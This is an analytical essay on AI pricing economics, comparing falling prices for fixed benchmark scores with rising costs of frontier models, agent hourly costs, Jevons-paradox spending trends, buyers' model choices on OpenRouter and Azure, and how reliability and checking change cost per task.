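His main evidence is that the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath fell to about a third in eight months, between o4-mini at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort. He estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. At 10x, an ability that costs $50,000 when it first appears would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

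Denain also doubts Ord's estimate of how poorly reinforcement learning scales. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord read the slopes from only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison Denain cites, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one for the same increase in computing, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

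Some of Ord's own observations support Denain. Ord notes that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a threefold saving within one generation. Ord attributes this saving to a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which will be much harder to afford again. But Denain expects savings from several sources, including distillation and more concise reasoning.

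Denain names several weaknesses in his evidence. Models below some size may never be able to do complex work, however well developers train them. Distilled models also tend to be more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities. He considers Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices poor evidence for this argument, since it left out reasoning models and was unusually exposed to contamination.

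Both could be right, because Ord describes the cost of using the newest abilities and Denain the cost of using the same ability later. The effect on a buyer with a fixed budget depends on how fast the two costs change. Suppose a buyer can spend $10 on a task. The record-setting model costs $100 in year 0, each later year's record costs three times as much as the last, and the cost of matching any given record falls tenfold a year. The year 0 record becomes affordable after one year. The year 1 record starts at $300 and becomes affordable about 1.5 years later, in year 2.5. The year 2 record starts at $900 and takes almost two years, becoming affordable shortly before year 4.

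The records come a year apart, but they become affordable about 1.5 years apart. With M for the yearly rise in the cost of a record and F for the yearly fall in the price of a fixed score, the general formula is:

speed at a fixed budget = record speed / (1 + ln M / ln F)

The formula gives these results for the range of rates in the MIT study:

| Yearly rise in the cost of a record | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | Speed at a fixed budget, compared with records |
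|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10x | 68% |
| 3x | 5x | 59% |
| 18x | 10x | 44% |
| 18x | 5x | 36% |

So a buyer with a fixed budget keeps getting better models but falls further behind the record each year. This assumes that both rates stay constant, but Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after a record and then more slowly. A slowdown would hurt this buyer more as records get more expensive, because those records need later price falls to come within the budget.

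The price of reaching an old score can fall quickly even when the best models are improving slowly or ordinary buyers aren't keeping up with them. If record scores stopped rising, the price of matching the last record would keep falling for a while.

### The hourly cost of AI agents

The same question matters for AI agents, which can work on a task for hours. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The growth in time horizons would be less impressive if costs were growing even faster than task length.

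In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart of each model's time horizon against its spending. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a human software engineer's $120. Each model's hourly rate is lowest at a certain task length, and longer tasks cost more per hour.

| Model | Task | Cost per hour of human work | Share of the human's cost |
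|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest point | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Where its curve starts to flatten | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | At its cheapest point | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | 290% |

By these figures, GPT-5 could do a 45-minute task for about $10, but a two-hour task cost about $240, or 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Because the model fails half the time at its time horizon, one success on the two-hour task would cost $480 on average, twice what the engineer would cost.

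The models on the chart with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. But he compared costs with time horizons, not release dates, and had only a few models. The prices of OpenAI's models also puzzled him, because METR had estimated them from the cost of o1, so the true costs might be several times lower.

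David Rein, who worked on GPQA and is now a researcher at METR, gave a lower estimate in a September 2025 interview for episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk. METR was limiting its agents to about 8 million tokens per task, which he thought cost at least ten times less than paying a qualified person to do the longer tasks. A rough calculation supports him. At GPT 5.2's weighted price of $4.81 per million tokens, 8 million tokens cost about $38, compared with $240 for two hours of an engineer's time. That is about six times cheaper, and agents reread a lot of stored text, which providers sell at a discount.

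So the claim that agents already cost as much as people probably relies on overestimated prices for OpenAI's models. Rein still expects very long tasks to become expensive, and thinks measuring success rates and costs together will then be important. Ord also seems less confident than before. In a reply in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes the result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

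Denain's objection also applies here. Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best when it came out, so the chart can't show how much a 45-minute task costs once a cheaper model can do it.

Using an hourly rate also means assuming that a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task. Another participant in the thread called this an implausible simplification. If a company can hand over a whole project instead of pieces that an employee has to check and put together, the longer task may be worth much more per hour, so a higher hourly cost could still be a good deal.

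## What buyers of deployed systems choose and pay

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from price lists and test runs. Companies' actual purchases look different, because a company can respond to a lower price by buying something else.

### Falling prices and rising bills

In *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Fortune, June 2026), Rogelberg reported that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Both figures come from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who called this "Jevons paradox in action" in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (2026).

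William Stanley Jevons was an English economist. In 1865 he observed that coal use had risen after Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a given job. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If a price falls by a factor F and nothing else changes:

growth in tokens bought = F^e

change in spending = F^(e − 1)

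When the price of tokens falls, buyers spend more in total only if their price elasticity of demand is above 1. After a tenfold price fall, buyers with an elasticity of 0.5 would use about three times as many tokens and spend about a third as much. Buyers with an elasticity of 1.5 would use about 32 times as many tokens and spend about three times as much.

We can't tell from Slok's spending figure which case applies, because the index behind it doesn't measure total spending. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* describes the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index as a measure of the effective price per million tokens, and Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index* describes it as a weighted average over more than 400 models. A doubled index therefore means that buyers paid twice as much per token on average, whether or not they bought more tokens. Chase attributes the rise to demand for computing power,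 but a shift by buyers to more expensive models would also raise the index. By August the index had fallen 20% from its May peak, according to Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak*.

Other evidence does suggest that spending rose. Rogelberg also cites the consulting firm Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Use was therefore 5.5 times as high, and spending about 2.75 times as high. If the lower price had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 2.5.

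Bain's analysts give a different explanation. Companies upgrade to newer models instead of saving money by keeping the old ones, and agents use more tokens per request because they take on longer tasks. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing technology costs, gives the example of AT&T, whose systems of cooperating agents went from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day between October 2025 and April 2026. Buyers who do more of the same work benefit directly when the price of a fixed score falls, but buyers who upgrade are no longer buying that score.

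The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that US firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. A few heavy users pull such averages up. Among customers of Ramp, a business payments company, TechInformed reports a median of $7,401 per employee per month for the top 1% of adopters and $12 for the typical adopter. The typical adopter's spending comes to $144 a year, about a tenth of the Atlanta Fed's average, and may mostly pay for a few subscriptions whose prices don't follow token prices.

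### Model choice on OpenRouter and Azure

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied what developers and companies buy. They combined OpenRouter's prices from July 2023 and its token counts for 2025 with records of companies' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. Neither source represents the whole market, since nearly half of recent OpenRouter use was programming and Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models.

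In December 2025, model prices varied by up to a hundredfold at almost any score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Across 152 models, the score alone explained only 10% of the variation in log input prices. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score, after adjusting for features such as the length of text they accept. Yet open-weight models' share of tokens was only 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% in August, and fell back to 25% in December.

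The price of matching GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32x a year. Over 2025, however, the average price of the tokens customers used stayed near $1 per million for input and between $2 and $4 for output, while the score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. So customers used much of the gain to get better models, which agrees with Bain's account. The thousandfold fall applies only to the price of GPT-4's level of performance, and most customers had moved to better models.

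Buyers didn't all move to the best model. The best models scored above 0.7 in December 2025, but 90% of tokens came from models at about 0.6 or below. Programmers used models averaging 0.51, and translators used models averaging 0.32. Users with legal questions paid the least of any group, at $0.16 per million input tokens, so what people pay doesn't seem to depend on how serious the work is.

A customer who stays with one closed model sees almost none of the price fall. In a given week, prices changed for only 0.9% of closed-model use, compared with 10.5% of open-weight use. New closed models also tend to launch at their predecessors' prices.

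*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an earlier study by one of the team, tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to see what happens when a new model arrives. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while use of rivals such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users quickly with no visible loss for comparable models. This method has no control group, so a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week could produce a similar jump. But MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports the same pattern for later releases, with new models rarely taking users from other companies.

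Price and score didn't determine which model was used most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on Aider Polyglot without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but Claude was still used more. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, which had been out for less than three weeks and whose first version was free but had usage limits for each developer. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that its brand or its fit with particular coding tools kept people using it.

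Fradkin also found that popular coding and chat apps used several models at once, but more than half of companies on Azure used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest put over 90% of their use through one model. An app's total combines many users' choices, which could explain the difference. A company that depends this heavily on one model has to test and adapt its systems before switching to a cheaper one.

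Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity by comparing hosts that sold the same open-weight model on the same day. Their preferred figure is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. At face value, a tenfold price fall would raise spending by about 29%. But the figure includes customers who moved from one host to another, which adds nothing to total demand, and OpenRouter's software often chooses the host itself, partly by price. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably lower, and they conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely. The response could be larger over several years, since companies need time to find uses for cheaper models. Still, 1.11 is well below the 2.5 implied by Bain's figures, which suggests that most of the growth in use had causes other than price, such as better models and new customers.

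### List prices, paid prices and sellers' costs

The average prices in the OpenRouter study are list prices weighted by use. They leave out discounts for stored text, which the team couldn't observe. Public price lists leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate and, as Zhu notes, the lower rates for requests processed in batches and for customers who commit to a certain amount of use.

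For companies that run agents, the discount on stored text may matter most. Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million tokens of stored text. The usual 3:1 weighting of input to output gives an average price of $6 per million tokens. If 95% of an agent's tokens are stored text, 4% are new input and 1% are output, the average is about 56 cents. A company that moved from chatbots to agents could pay about a tenth as much per token with no change in list prices, but its bill could still rise if it used enough additional tokens. Not every seller offers this discount. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post about 1,752 listings from 44 sellers, finds the discount in only about one listing in five, with an average saving of 66%.

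According to Ramp, its customers paid an average of $0.07 per million tokens for GPT-5 nano, $1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, $1.42 for GPT-5.5 and $2.31 for GPT-4o in April 2026. GPT-4o was the oldest of these models and the most expensive, perhaps because its users had less cached input or longer answers. In Epoch AI's data, a model with GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond was available for $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024, so the companies still using GPT-4o sixteen months later were paying about 19 times that price.

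The average price buyers pay can also fall because they choose weaker models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price fell 41%, from $1.15 to $0.68, between March and September 2026. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the drop to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, including an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, and to companies steering employees away from the most expensive models. Only the price cuts make a given level of ability cheaper.

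The price an index reports also depends on how it averages. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) gave a price of $5.11 per million tokens for the leading models on OpenRouter on 22 October 2026. Its totals for the same day, $32.0 million for 28.1 trillion tokens, average $1.14 per million. The first figure is higher because it weights each model by the money spent on it, so expensive models count for more. For example, if buyers use equal numbers of tokens from two models priced at $1 and $10 per million, the average price per million tokens is $5.50, but the average weighted by spending is $9.18.

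Any of these prices may differ from the cost of running the model. Patil (2026) calculates in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* that producing a million output tokens on the same type of chip can cost from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how busy the chip is. A host with idle machines may therefore sell below its average cost to fill them. PitchBook claims in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) that the lowest prices on the market are already below the cost of serving the models, with investors paying the difference. If so, some of the lowest prices in a fixed-score series may not last.

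### Reliability, speed and the cost of checking

A benchmark price also leaves out features that buyers care about. Hosts of the same open-weight model differ in how quickly they start to answer, and in 14% of Demirer and colleagues' observations the delay was more than five times the shortest available. Some hosts also accept less text per request, which matters to a company that needs a model to read a long contract but not on GPQA Diamond, where the questions are short. GPQA Diamond is also a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure whether a model can search a database or operate other software.

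Price still matters more than delay to buyers choosing between hosts. By the team's preferred estimates, doubling the price cuts use by more than half, and doubling the delay cuts it by about 9%. But these estimates compare hosts of the same model, so they can't show how much buyers would pay for a more reliable model.

The value of reliability depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a company uses a model to copy contract terms into a database. Models A and B have the same benchmark score, but A costs 50 cents per contract and B costs 5 cents. An employee who costs $60 an hour spends one minute checking each result and 20 minutes repairing each failure. The contracts are longer and messier than the benchmark questions, and A fails on 4% of them while B fails on 10%.

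cost per contract = model price + checking + failure rate × repair cost

| Cost per contract | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model price | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Checking | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Repairs | $0.80 | $2.00 |
| Total | $2.30 | $3.05 |

Model B costs a tenth as much to run as model A, but the company pays a third more in total per contract with B. B saves 45 cents per contract on the model price, and 2.25 extra failures per hundred contracts, or 27 extra seconds of checking per contract, would cancel that saving. If the employee also misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $200, the total cost per contract is $3.02 with A and $4.85 with B.

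The result reverses if software can recognise a failure for free and the model can try again. The company then pays only the cost per solved task, which is 52 cents for A and under 6 cents for B. Code with good automatic tests comes close to this case, while legal and medical work usually doesn't. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work. That would move the cost of failed attempts to the seller, but somebody would still have to decide whether the work was complete.

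Further price falls would make little difference to the company with the contracts. If model A became ten times cheaper, the cost per contract would fall about 20%, from $2.30 to $1.85. Cutting the model's failure rate from 4% to 2% at the old price would save 40 cents, almost as much.
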